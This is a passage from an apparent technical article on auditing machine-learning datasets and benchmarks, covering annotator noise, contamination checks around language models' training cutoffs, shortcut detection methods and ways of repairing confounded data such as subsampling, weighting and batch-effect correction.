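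Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this step. Ten annotators give a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, and the errors don't cancel when the two pools differ in quality. Suppose annotators accept clear photos 90% of the time and ambiguous ones 60% of the time, and clear photos make up 90% of the original test set but only half of the new candidates. Among photos that exactly eight of ten annotators accepted, about 94% of the originals are clear, compared with 62% of the candidates. The true selection frequency of these photos averages 88% for the originals and 78% for the candidates, although the measured value is 80% for both.

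To check whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both sets to 40 new annotators each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the earlier measurements, the new images had scored slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. Both figures probably rose because the new study screened its annotators more strictly, but the annotators didn't know which set an image came from. The original data also suggested that noise was a cause. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

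They then standardised the accuracy on the new set to the original distribution of selection frequencies:

| Method | Average accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 points (± 1.0) |
| Standardised by the 40 annotators' measurements | 5.7 points |
| With a general correction for the remaining noise | 4.6 points |
| With a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

Selection frequency accounts for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points by the last estimate. The classifiers were less accurate on the new images mostly because people also found more of those images doubtful. The adjustment also weakens the argument that the classifiers had not overfit to the old test set, because each point of progress on the old set now corresponds to 1.01 points on the new one (±0.09) instead of 1.13.

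The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. Some annotators accept images more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction doesn't model. The original images had also passed two rounds of selection, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the new ones had passed only one.

*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) still called the drop unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of it to another difference in composition. More of the new images show several objects, and a classifier gets no credit for naming any object but the labeled one. This explanation may overlap with selection frequency, so the shares of the drop attributed to each can't simply be added.

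Anyone who matches benchmarks on a noisy measurement should measure the matched items again. Reusing the first measurements would have hidden the problem here, because the items were chosen so that those measurements would agree across the two sets.

### Weighting by density ratios

Often no single attribute captures the difference between two benchmarks. An analyst can then weight each item by its density ratio, which is how much more common such an item is in the target benchmark than in the one the model took. As in DetectShift, the predicted odds from a source classifier trained on equal numbers from both can serve as the estimate:

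weight(x) = h(x) / (1 − h(x))

Here h(x) is the predicted probability that item x comes from the target. These probabilities need to be accurate, since a classifier can classify the source of most items correctly and still give overconfident probabilities.

With only two strata, this gives the same result as standardisation. When Model 1's result is converted from the easier benchmark to the harder one, each easy question gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each hard question a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted score is 66%. These weights reduce precision, so 1,000 questions give a score only about as precise as 500 equally weighted ones would.

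Overlap is again necessary, and items with the same x must have the same expected score in both benchmarks. If x leaves out something that affects difficulty, the weighting won't correct for it.

### Road tests in different traffic

Companies that develop self-driving cars face this problem whenever they compare software versions, because each version drives in different traffic. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a weighting method for such comparisons. Its main dataset has about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, in which another vehicle cuts in. A network summarises each recording as 64 numbers, and a source classifier predicts which of two sets each recording came from.

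With the driving software kept the same, the classifier distinguished data from different weeks in one region with 53.3% accuracy and data from different regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy. These accuracies imply total variation distances of at least 0.07 and 0.33.

The total variation distance between two sets of recordings limits how much a difference in traffic can distort a comparison of their scores. If a metric runs from 0 to M, that difference can change its average by at most M times the distance. For a yes-or-no metric and a distance of 0.07, the limit is 7 percentage points. But the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart gives only a lower bound on the distance, so an auditor can't use it to guarantee a limit.

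The limit can also be far above the actual effect. Lu and colleagues measured how often the ride became uncomfortable, and this rate differed by only 0.0016 between weeks (0.0624 against 0.0608) because most of the changes in traffic had little to do with comfort.

Their correction has three steps:

1. Check the classifier's accuracy. If it is barely above chance, no correction is needed. If it is above roughly 60%, the traffic differs too widely for a local correction, so the comparison between regions gets none.
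2. Find groups of similar recordings in which one period is clearly over-represented. In the weekly data, these groups included U-turns, large vehicles cutting in, and slowing for roadworks.
3. Weight the recordings in each group by the ratio of its shares in the two periods, with a cap on large weights, and leave all other recordings at a weight of 1.

On synthetic data with a known answer, the correction reduced the error from 0.063 to 0.018. Lu and colleagues also tried it on three days of general driving, with about 90,000 recordings a day. They used the first day to estimate the event rate on the other two:

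| Target day | Actual rate | First day's rate | Error | Weighted estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.011485 | 0.011001 | 4.21% | 0.011412 | 0.63% |
| Third | 0.011764 | 0.011001 | 6.49% | 0.011650 | 0.97% |

These results are less impressive than they look because there may have been little bias to correct. Even if the recordings are independent, each daily rate has a standard error of about 0.00035, or 3%, so the rates for the first two days differ by about as much as chance would typically produce.

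Another possible explanation for the close match is that weighting the first day's recordings to resemble the second day's partly copies the second day's outcomes, including their random variation. The 64 numbers describe the test car's own speed and acceleration as well as the traffic, and the discomfort score comes from the same kind of data.

This would be a serious problem when comparing two software versions, which these experiments didn't do. If a new version brakes more sharply, its recordings will look different, and the weighting could remove part of the difference that the engineers want to measure. Computing the weights only from conditions that the software can't influence, such as the road layout and the starting positions of other vehicles, would be safer. The choice of summary also matters, since the method found no groups to correct when the summary had 128 numbers instead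 of 64.

### Items from before and after a training cutoff

Researchers often compare a language model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A higher score on the older items may mean that the model memorised them or that the newer items are harder. If a model scores 80% on the older items and 60% on the newer ones, either explanation could account for the whole difference.

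Published comparisons show how hard it is to tell whether a model scores lower on newer problems because it memorised older ones or because the problems changed. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's programming rating fell by nearly 600 points over a few recent contests, and lists changes in contest style as a possible contributor. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model solved 58.5% of problems from the 1983–2024 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only 36.7% of those from 2025. The paper attributes the drop mainly to harder problems, because the model got every 2025 problem right when it finished its reasoning, but finished less often. That doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model may also finish more easily when it remembers a problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural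 Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that three models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but results for two other competitions were mixed or reversed.

Restricting a benchmark to new items avoids most memorisation but changes the benchmark's composition. *CurveShift* (2026) keeps only programming problems that appeared after each model's release. Because this changes the composition, it describes the result as a robustness check rather than a correction for contamination.

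Human scores offer one way to adjust for differences in difficulty. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two competitions, AIME and HMMT. It used the scores of humans at the same percentile in both years to estimate how much a model's score should change. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this estimate predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems are probably less common in training data.

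This is good evidence of memorisation in the extreme case. The smaller discrepancies are weaker evidence, because each edition has only 30 problems. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than they suited people, many models would show the same excess.

### Why scores alone cannot settle the question

A model legitimately knows more about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five recent models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. An auditor using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorised answers.

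They also prove that more data of the same kind can't solve the problem. For questions from before the cutoff,

observed error = error without memorisation − benefit of memorisation

and the scores reveal only the left-hand side. If the observed error is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the benefit could be anything from 0 to 0.85. This also undermines reassuring results. *ALE-Bench* (2025) takes the absence of a notable change around the cutoff as a sign that contamination is minimal, but memorised older problems that were also harder could produce the same flat pattern.

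Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to obtain extra information that can narrow the range. One is to look for a sudden change in performance at the cutoff, assuming that difficulty and background knowledge change gradually while memorisation stops at that date. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024, relative to newer models on the same problems. Neither model showed a significant drop at any other date tested. A general change in difficulty would be unlikely to cause a drop only at each model's own cutoff.

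The other method is to use a control model that can't have memorised questions from either period. Both models' results must first be standardised to the same mix of questions. Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's rises from 0.18 to 0.21. The control's increase of 0.03 reflects difficulty and recency, so the other 0.03 of the tested model's increase is the estimated benefit of memorisation. This assumes that, without memorisation, the tested model's error would have risen by the same amount as the control's. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control, the estimate for one model rose to 0.055. With a better-matched control, none of the five models in this analysis showed significant memorisation, although the analysis could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

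To validate the methods, they trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, with the outcomes removed for one copy. The copy trained with the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other. The true average benefit per question was 0.024, so a jump can reveal memorisation but overstate its size. At the highest dose, the benefit was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 for the hardest fifth, so the same amount of leakage can inflate one benchmark's score much more than another's.

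### Rewording the same item

Researchers can avoid comparing different items by testing a model on two versions of the same item. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, wrote two kinds of question from dated research papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions copied from the abstracts, most models did worse on papers from after their cutoff, by up to about 5 points. On multi-step problems that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 points. Rewording LiveCodeBench problems also removed the clear decline for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

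If the newer papers had simply been harder, scores on both kinds of question should have fallen. Memorization of the exact wording would explain the difference, but filling in blanks in an abstract also requires familiarity with terminology, which may go out of date faster than mathematical skill. The researchers acknowledge that the papers' difficulty may also have changed over time.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried to group models by whether their training data could have included a benchmark, but ran into the overlap problem. In one collection of results, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. In another, the clean models were few and weak, and the estimated effect on one benchmark changed sign depending on the averaging method.

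Xiao and Cheng then compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. Paraphrasing can also change a question's difficulty. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even clean models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases. They therefore subtracted a clean base model's gap from each model's gap. The remaining gap averaged 18.7 points for models deliberately trained on the test questions and −1.2 points for two models trained only on the legitimate training data. The method did not detect models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but a further comparison with newly written questions did.

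The rankings of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The models are from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for current ones. It also applies only to models scored on the same tests. Inflating every model's score by a similar amount doesn't change their ranking, but it would distort a comparison between a score on a leaked benchmark and a score on a fresh one.

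## Why the audit comes before model fitting, and what it cannot settle

Here, "before model fitting" means before anyone has fitted the task model or seen its score, and most of the checks described so far can run at that stage. An audit may still fit small models, such as source classifiers and bag-of-words baselines, because their scores are not results that a developer hopes to report. G-AUDIT's optional worst-case estimate comes closest to fitting the task model. There are several arguments for auditing first, some stronger than others.

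### What a good test score can hide

As in the two-hospital example, a random test split contains the same shortcut as the training data, so a larger test set only measures the misleading score more precisely.

RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, shows how long this can go unnoticed. Reported accuracy on it has risen from around 90% to 98.8% since its release in 2015. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach found identification codes from the lawsuits on 92% of the pages. A classifier given only features of these codes chose the right one of 16 categories 69% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Removing the codes lowered a leading model's accuracy by 11 percentage points. About 35% of the test documents also had a copy or near-copy in the training data. The validation data, which developers use to tune their models, had nearly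 the same share of copies, so tuning would not have revealed the problem.

A high score can look suspicious only to someone who has already checked the data. Larson and Leach judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, using category definitions they had to write themselves because the original release had none. If the test labels have the same error rate, a model that matches 98.8% of them must match wrong labels on at least 9.3% of the documents.

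Testing on another dataset is a better safeguard, but two datasets can share a shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examines this for SQuAD, a popular question-answering dataset. Models trained on most of the other datasets in the study relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD. Models trained on the two exceptions, AdversarialQA and NewsQA, still relied significantly on three and four of the seven shortcuts, respectively. Using a shared shortcut could even raise a model's score on the second dataset. The second dataset usually paired with RVL-CDIP comes from the same tobacco archive. Of 34 papers that reported results on RVL-CDIP, 29 tested document classification only on data from that archive.

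An early audit also gives the developer more ways to fix a problem. If the developer finds the imbalance between hospitals A and B in the source-by-label table while both are still supplying X-rays, they can ask A for more healthy patients and B for more diseased ones. Only people who control the collection have this option. Somebody who downloads a ten-year-old benchmark can't change how its makers gathered it, but can still decide whether to use it.

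### Choosing the data without seeing the result

A further reason for auditing first comes from studies that estimate a treatment's effect without a randomised experiment. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, defines design as all the thinking, collecting, organising and analysing done before anyone sees outcome data. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the treatments before any outcomes exist, so they can't arrange the groups to favour one answer. Rubin argues that researchers working with existing records should get the same protection by removing the outcomes from the dataset until the design is complete.

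One of Rubin's examples compares the death rates of American men who smoked cigarettes with those of men who smoked cigars or pipes. The cigarette smokers were younger on average. Before looking at the death records, an analyst divides the men into nine age groups and checks that each group contains both kinds of smoker, with similar ages. Averaged over the nine groups, the death rate is about 50% higher for cigarette smokers, whereas a comparison without age groups leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. An analyst who expected cigarettes to be harmless and started with that comparison would have had little reason to think about age.

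In a dataset audit, the task model's score, rather than the label, corresponds to Rubin's outcome. The auditor needs the labels to build the source-by-label table. Only the score has to stay hidden, because somebody might want to improve it. Rubin also expects some datasets to fail at the design stage because they lack important attributes or their groups barely overlap. The COVID-19 collections would have failed for lack of overlap, since their positive and negative images came from different places.

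Rubin supports the principle with a US government study of breast cancer surgery. Its analysts removed the survival data from about 5,000 records, balanced the patients on about twenty attributes that might have influenced the choice of operation, and then compared survival. The results generally agreed with those of six randomised trials. This is encouraging, but no second team analysed the same records with the survival data visible, so the study can't show how much hiding the outcomes helped.

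Zhang and Sabbaghi (2022), in *Distributed Design for Causal Inferences on Big Observational Data*, adapt the principle to datasets with too many attributes for one analyst. Each of several designers receives some of the attributes, sends the others a summary and proposes a way to match the groups. The winning proposal is the one that scores best on a measure of balance chosen in advance, and no designer sees the outcomes. Auditors could divide up a large machine-learning dataset in a similar way.

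Hiding the result is useful even when researchers are honest. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that a researcher can run a single analysis, for good reasons, and still get a misleading p-value. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the researcher would have followed the same procedure whatever the data had looked like. If different data would have led to a different but equally reasonable analysis, there were more ways to find a significant result than the p-value accounts for.

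Gelman and Loken compare two psychology studies of the menstrual cycle. One defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 and compared it with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both found significant effects. The first study also excluded 31% of its participants for imprecise or unconfident answers, yet in one sample of 24 women it kept 9 who did not meet its own criteria. Gelman and Loken argue that each choice can seem obvious to a researcher who has seen only one set of data, and they don't accuse anyone of searching for a significant result.

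Developers make similar choices when they decide which hospital to drop or how to treat near-duplicates. Suppose ten exclusion rules are equally defensible, and each gives a score with an independent random error of one percentage point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Real rules would leave mostly the same images in the test set, so the effect would be smaller. A developer can also bias the result without trying all ten rules, by investigating the data only after a disappointing score.

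But hiding the score has limits. Gelman and Loken write that they could never have come up with their own most important hypotheses in advance. They also see little value in registering an analysis plan for public data that researchers already know well. The same is true of any popular benchmark, such as RVL-CDIP, because an auditor can hardly avoid knowing how well models do on it. An auditor can also adjust the audit after seeing its results, as the mammography researchers did when they chose how to judge CBIS-DDSM.

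When new data are easy to get, Gelman and Loken suggest exploring freely and then confirming the finding with a fixed procedure on a new sample. They cite psychologists who retested their own significant result this way. The new sample had an estimated 99% chance of detecting the effect, but the p-value was 0.59. An auditor can similarly search one part of a dataset for suspicious attributes and test them on another part.

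### Differences that a model may not use

An audit can also find a harmless difference, and a developer who discards data because of it loses training examples needlessly. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Esther Xin tested this possibility on GooseReason-0.7M, a collection of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models by reinforcement learning. The dataset's creators made each question by hiding a passage of a real document and having a language model write wrong alternatives. The right answer is therefore the only option taken from a real document, so a model could learn to recognise real text instead of solving the problem.

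Xin first gave a classifier five surface statistics for each answer option, including the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. On 315,499 options, the classifier distinguished real from generated text with an AUC of 0.562. This is a weak signal, below the 0.60 at which the mammography researchers would stop to investigate. The AUC was about 0.58 for mathematics and for general science, but 0.416 for programming, worse than guessing.

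Xin looked at ten programming questions and found that the wrong answers were copies of the right one with one small change, such as a reversed comparison. But nearly identical options should give an AUC of about 0.5, and with over 100,000 options, chance can't explain the observed 0.416. One possible cause is that options from the same question ended up on both sides of the train/test split. A classifier trained on three wrong versions would then tend to reject the almost identical right one.

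Xin trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to find out whether a model would use the difference. Xin trained one copy on the original questions and the other, the control, on questions in which another model had rewritten every option, right or wrong, to remove the difference. Xin then gave both copies three versions of a test. The last version restored one wrong option to its original wording, and a model that preferred unaltered text should have tended to choose that option.

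| Training data | Original test | All options rewritten | One wrong option restored | Fall between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Rewritten (control) | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The fall in accuracy, which Xin calls the exploitation gap, was no larger for the model trained on original data. But this is weak evidence that the model ignored the difference. Each question has four options, so chance is 0.25, and both models scored below that on the rewritten questions. Accuracy this low gives little indication of which cues a model would use if it learned the task. Xin trained each model once, for 60 steps of eight examples, so each trained on at most 480 of its 3,000 questions. With 900 test questions, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of roughly 0.027 if the answers are independent, so the original data could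 have increased reliance on the shortcut by a few percentage points without the test detecting it.

The test may also have measured the wrong behaviour. The restored option is a wrong answer, so a language model wrote it. A model that had learned to prefer human writing would be no more likely to choose it and might even avoid it, which would shrink the gap. Xin acknowledges the small training budget and concludes only that the result is evidence against a shortcut that models learn easily.

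Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, provide better evidence that models use some differences and ignore others. They studied MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, in four steps:

1. A language model proposes patterns that might give away the label, each written as a short piece of code that can check any example.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
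3. A second language model edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and a third checks the edits.
4. The researchers measure how much each edit changes the task model's prediction.

The first two steps, which audit the dataset, found ten patterns. BERT, a widely used language model, relied on nine of them, while its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this combination multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. Three other patterns that predicted contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa.

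This result qualifies another argument for auditing first, that one audit serves every later model. The list of suspicious patterns carries over, but each model needs its own test to find out which ones it uses. A more capable model is not always safer. On a test designed to defeat one of MNLI's shortcuts, RoBERTa, the more capable model, scored 74% and BERT 52%. But when Ravuru and Srivastava trained both to detect toxic comments, RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group of comments was 56% and BERT's was 59%.

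Editing a sentence to remove one pattern can change other things about it, and the researchers often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. Of 100 edits checked, 94 kept the right answer. The researchers also tested 13 patterns in film reviews, all of them words that express an opinion, and none had a significant effect on BERT. BERT may still use such words, because an edit that preserves the reviewer's opinion has to leave others in place or add new ones.

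### What audits of fitted models have found

Some faults came to light only because somebody questioned a fitted model. An early example involves classifiers that predict whether two proteins bind to each other from their amino acid sequences alone. In *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology*, Eid, Elmarakeby and colleagues (2021) tested seven of these classifiers on three datasets. The best AUCs averaged 0.83, 0.99 and 0.92. When they trained the classifiers on the first two datasets and tested them on independent data, the AUC fell by an average of 0.14 and 0.33, respectively.

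To find out why, Eid and colleagues replaced the protein sequences with random ones. This should have reduced the classifiers to guessing, but their AUCs changed by no more than 0.01 on average. The classifiers had learned how often each protein appeared in binding and non-binding pairs in the training data. If a protein occurs in 40 pairs that bind and 2 that don't, guessing that its next pair will bind is usually right. A formula based only on these counts came within 0.06 of the best AUC on all three datasets.

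That formula needs no fitted model, so anyone could have applied it before training. But the idea of counting proteins had been missing until Eid and colleagues took it from an earlier team's observation about how such classifiers behave. Similarly, other researchers noticed the identification codes in RVL-CDIP when they used explanation methods on trained document classifiers, and Larson and Leach later measured how much the codes revealed. A fitted model can therefore suggest a check that nobody thought of beforehand. But explanations can also be falsely reassuring, as the retinal attention maps were.

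Linear probes can also mislead, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognise blond hair on 10,000 photographs, all but 50 of which showed either blond women or non-blond men, and another on a more balanced set. A probe recovered gender almost equally well from both, with an AUC of 0.982 for the biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one. Yet the biased network was only 21% accurate on the combination of gender and hair colour it classified worst, while the balanced network did far better.

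Their method, OSCAR, separated the two. After the researchers removed what the balanced network's ranking of image regions explained, the biased network's ranking correlated at 0.96 with the ranking of a network trained to predict gender. The correlation became negative as they added more exceptions to the training data. When they reduced the influence of the regions OSCAR had identified, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%, while weakening regions in the wrong places left it at about 21%. The same treatment made little difference for chest X-rays, where traces of a patient's sex seem to be spread across the whole image.

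OSCAR needs roughly aligned images, a recorded attribute and enough exceptions to train a balanced network. Achara and colleagues also created the imbalance themselves, so they knew what to look for. A table of gender against hair colour, which gives a Cramér's V of 0.99, would have revealed it. OSCAR adds evidence that a particular network uses the link, and shows where in the image it does so.

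A probe can also raise a false alarm. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin cancer classifier on images without an artificial mark, so it could not have learned to use the mark as a shortcut. They then audited it on images in which the mark was increasingly common among melanomas. The probe's score for the mark rose with this correlation, up to 12% of the total for all the attributes and diagnoses tested. This rise came entirely from the composition of the audit data.

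Their alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's representations each attribute explains after accounting for the other attributes and the label. By this measure, the mark explained less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers. In a classifier trained with the mark on 90% of melanomas, it explained 43% of the variation at the output.

### Which questions each stage can answer

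| Question | Before the task model is fitted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source predict the label? | Yes, by counting | No fitted model needed |
| Does the input reveal the source? | A source classifier can show that it does, but not that it doesn't | A probe can test one model's representations |
| Does the model use the shortcut? | Unknown | Edited inputs or a comparison with a balanced model can show this |
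| How well will the model work at a new hospital? | At most a worst-case estimate | Held-out sources give an estimate if the new hospital resembles them |
| Is there a shortcut that nobody recorded? | Blind baselines can give a hint | Unexplained variation or clusters of errors can give a hint |

Auditing the data first also saves work, because most tests of a fitted model need a list of suspect patterns to check. Ravuru and Srivastava had to edit examples for only ten patterns because the statistical tests had already ruled out the rest.

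Shortcuts that nobody recorded are the hardest to find at either stage. OSCAR and the later method in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* both need a column for the attribute. UNMASK doesn't need a column, but it can find only patterns that a short piece of code can describe, which excludes most differences in topic or writing style. ICON reports how much of the variation the listed attributes leave unexplained. A large remainder may come from an unknown shortcut, but it may also come from real signs of disease, or from a listed attribute that the network encodes in a way a linear method misses.

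Other methods search for groups of examples on which a model often fails, without anyone having to specify beforehand what the examples have in common. They can find a shortcut only if it sometimes gives the wrong answer in the test data. Suppose every clinic in a dataset places a ruler beside suspicious moles and never beside harmless ones, and nobody records the rulers. A model that relies on the rulers would make no errors, even on images from clinics held out of training. An auditor might still notice the rulers by looking through the images or by testing a classifier on the skin around the mole. Otherwise, the fault would appear only when the model was used on photographs from a clinic that doesn't follow this practice.

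## Repairing or rejecting a dataset that fails

When a dataset fails its audit, the developer has to repair or reject it. Repairs range from changing which examples the dataset contains, which is the most reliable, to altering the examples so that the sources look alike, which is the least reliable. The two-hospital example, with 900 diseased and 100 healthy patients from hospital A and 100 diseased and 900 healthy from hospital B, shows the drawbacks of each repair.

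### Collecting the missing combinations

The strongest repair is to collect the missing images. Adding 800 healthy patients from hospital A and 800 diseased patients from hospital B would bring the dataset to 3,600 images, 900 for each combination of hospital and label. This would remove the link between hospital and disease without discarding or altering any images. It works only if both hospitals still supply data and see enough of these patients.

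New images can also introduce a new shortcut. If A has bought another scanner in the meantime, 800 of its 900 healthy images will carry that scanner's traces and none of its diseased images will. Also collecting images from new diseased patients at A would weaken this link between scanner and diagnosis. The auditor should add the scanner and the year to the counts and run the checks again.

### Restricting the dataset to one source

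If nobody can collect more data, the developer can drop hospital B. All the images then come from hospital A, so the hospital can't predict the label. Alutaibi and Alazmi repaired their retinal dataset this way. Dropping a source works only if the remaining one has both labels and doesn't contain several cohorts. Mount Sinai, for example, contained separate cohorts from its wards and emergency department. In this example, dropping B leaves only 100 healthy patients and no second hospital on which to test the model.

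A benchmark can instead keep its sources apart. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 19 public datasets for predicting whether borrowers will default. Developers fit and score a model on each dataset separately, then average the 19 scores. No model trains on two datasets at once, so none can gain by recognising which dataset a loan came from.

### Matching and subsampling

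To keep both hospitals, the developer can select 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients from each. This leaves 400 of the 2,000 images and lowers Cramér's V from 0.8 to 0. The rule that predicts disease from the hospital is then right only half the time.

The split doesn't have to be even, since the dependence disappears whenever both hospitals have the same disease rate. Keeping all 1,000 images from A, plus 100 diseased and 11 healthy ones from B, would preserve 1,111 images. But the extra images would add almost no information about how diseased and healthy patients differ within a hospital, because there are so few healthy patients to compare with.

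If other attributes also differ between diseased and healthy patients, the developer can match patients on them, for example by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age from the same hospital. Exact matches soon run out as attributes are added. Stuart cites a 1947 study in which groups of 671 and 523 people yielded only 23 pairs that agreed on six attributes. The usual solution is to match on a propensity score, which combines the attributes into one number, here the probability that a patient is diseased given age, sex, hospital and so on.

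Matching usually limits how far apart two scores may be and excludes patients without a close enough partner. This can change the population the dataset represents. Stuart suggests defining such exclusions by one or two attributes where possible, so that readers can tell, for example, that the dataset now has no patients over 80. The developer should not match on signs that the disease produces, such as shadows on the lungs, because that would remove what the model is supposed to learn.

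Neither subsampling nor matching reliably removes a link between the label and a difference that nobody recorded.

### Weighting the examples

Weighting keeps every image but makes some count more than others in training. Each image gets the weight

weight = expected count / actual count

where the expected count is the one from the source-by-label table, 500 for every cell. The 1,800 images in the large cells get a weight of 500/900, or about 0.56, and the 200 in the small cells get a weight of 5. Each combination then counts as 500 images.

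Weighting reduces precision. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 2,000² / 5,556 = 720. That is more than the 400 that subsampling leaves, but far fewer than 2,000.

Rare combinations make weighting fragile. If A had only 5 healthy patients and B only 5 diseased ones, each of those ten images would get a weight of 100. Together they would carry half the total weight, and the effective number would drop to about 40. Analysts often cap extreme weights, although Stuart notes that there is little guidance on where to set the cap. In the original example, a cap of 2 would leave part of the shortcut in place:

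| Repair | Images used | Effective number | Cramér's V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 1,600 more images | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Keep hospital A only, with labels weighted equally | 1,000 | 360 | Not defined |
| Subsample to 100 per combination | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Weight all images | 2,000 | 720 | 0 |
| Weight all images, with a cap of 2 | 2,000 | 1,446 | 0.43 |

Reweighting may also have little effect on a network large enough to fit every training image, because it has almost no errors left to weight. Reweighting brought no gain in Fomin's collection of prompts, where most datasets had only one label.

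The test data need the same repair as the training data. Otherwise, a rule based only on the hospital could still score higher than a model that had learned to assess the lungs.

### When a combination is empty

Suppose A supplied only diseased patients and B only healthy ones. Subsampling would have to cut every combination to the size of the smallest, which is zero. The weight for healthy patients at A would be 500/0, with no images to apply it to. Stuart's example is a survey in which every teenager who uses drugs heavily also drinks heavily, so nobody can separate the effects of the two habits from its data.

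*Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* calls the same fault "extreme yet not uncommon" in laboratory experiments. It occurs there when each group of samples processed together contains only one treatment. Genes that the treatment doesn't affect can then appear to respond to it, and may rank above genes that it does affect.

If a dataset has many sources, the developer can drop the sources that contain only one label and keep the rest. If it has only two sources, each with a single label, the developer can only collect more data or reject the dataset.

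### How harmonisation works

Harmonisation tries to remove the differences between sources from the examples themselves. Many of its methods come from genomics, where laboratories measure the activity of thousands of genes in batches of samples. Measurements can shift between batches because of a new chemical supply or a different machine, and researchers call these shifts batch effects. A simple model of one measurement is

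measurement = overall average + effect of the group + effect of the batch + random error

The simplest correction subtracts each batch's average from all its measurements. This works well if the batches contain the same mix of patients. For the two hospitals, suppose an image's brightness is 50 in healthy patients and 60 in diseased ones, and A's scanner adds 4:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
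| Diseased, as recorded | 64 | 60 |
| Healthy, as recorded | 54 | 50 |
| Hospital average | 63 | 51 |
| Diseased, after correction | 1 | 9 |
| Healthy, after correction | −9 | −1 |

A's average is higher mainly because more of its patients are ill, so subtracting it removes part of the disease effect along with the scanner effect. The true difference between diseased and healthy patients is 10. In the pooled data it is 13.2 before the correction and 3.6 after it. Diseased patients at the two hospitals differed by 4 before the correction and differ by 8 after it.

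ComBat, the most widely used method of this kind, adjusts the spread of each measurement as well as its average. It also makes the estimates for small batches more stable by pooling information across all the genes. Users can specify each sample's group, so that ComBat estimates the batch effect from comparisons within groups. In the example, it would then correctly subtract about 4 from A's images and preserve the difference of 10.

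### False confidence after correction

In *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) explain another problem with supplying the groups. The estimated batch effect always contains some error, so subtracting it adds the same error to every sample in the batch. A later analysis that treats the samples as independent does not account for this shared error.

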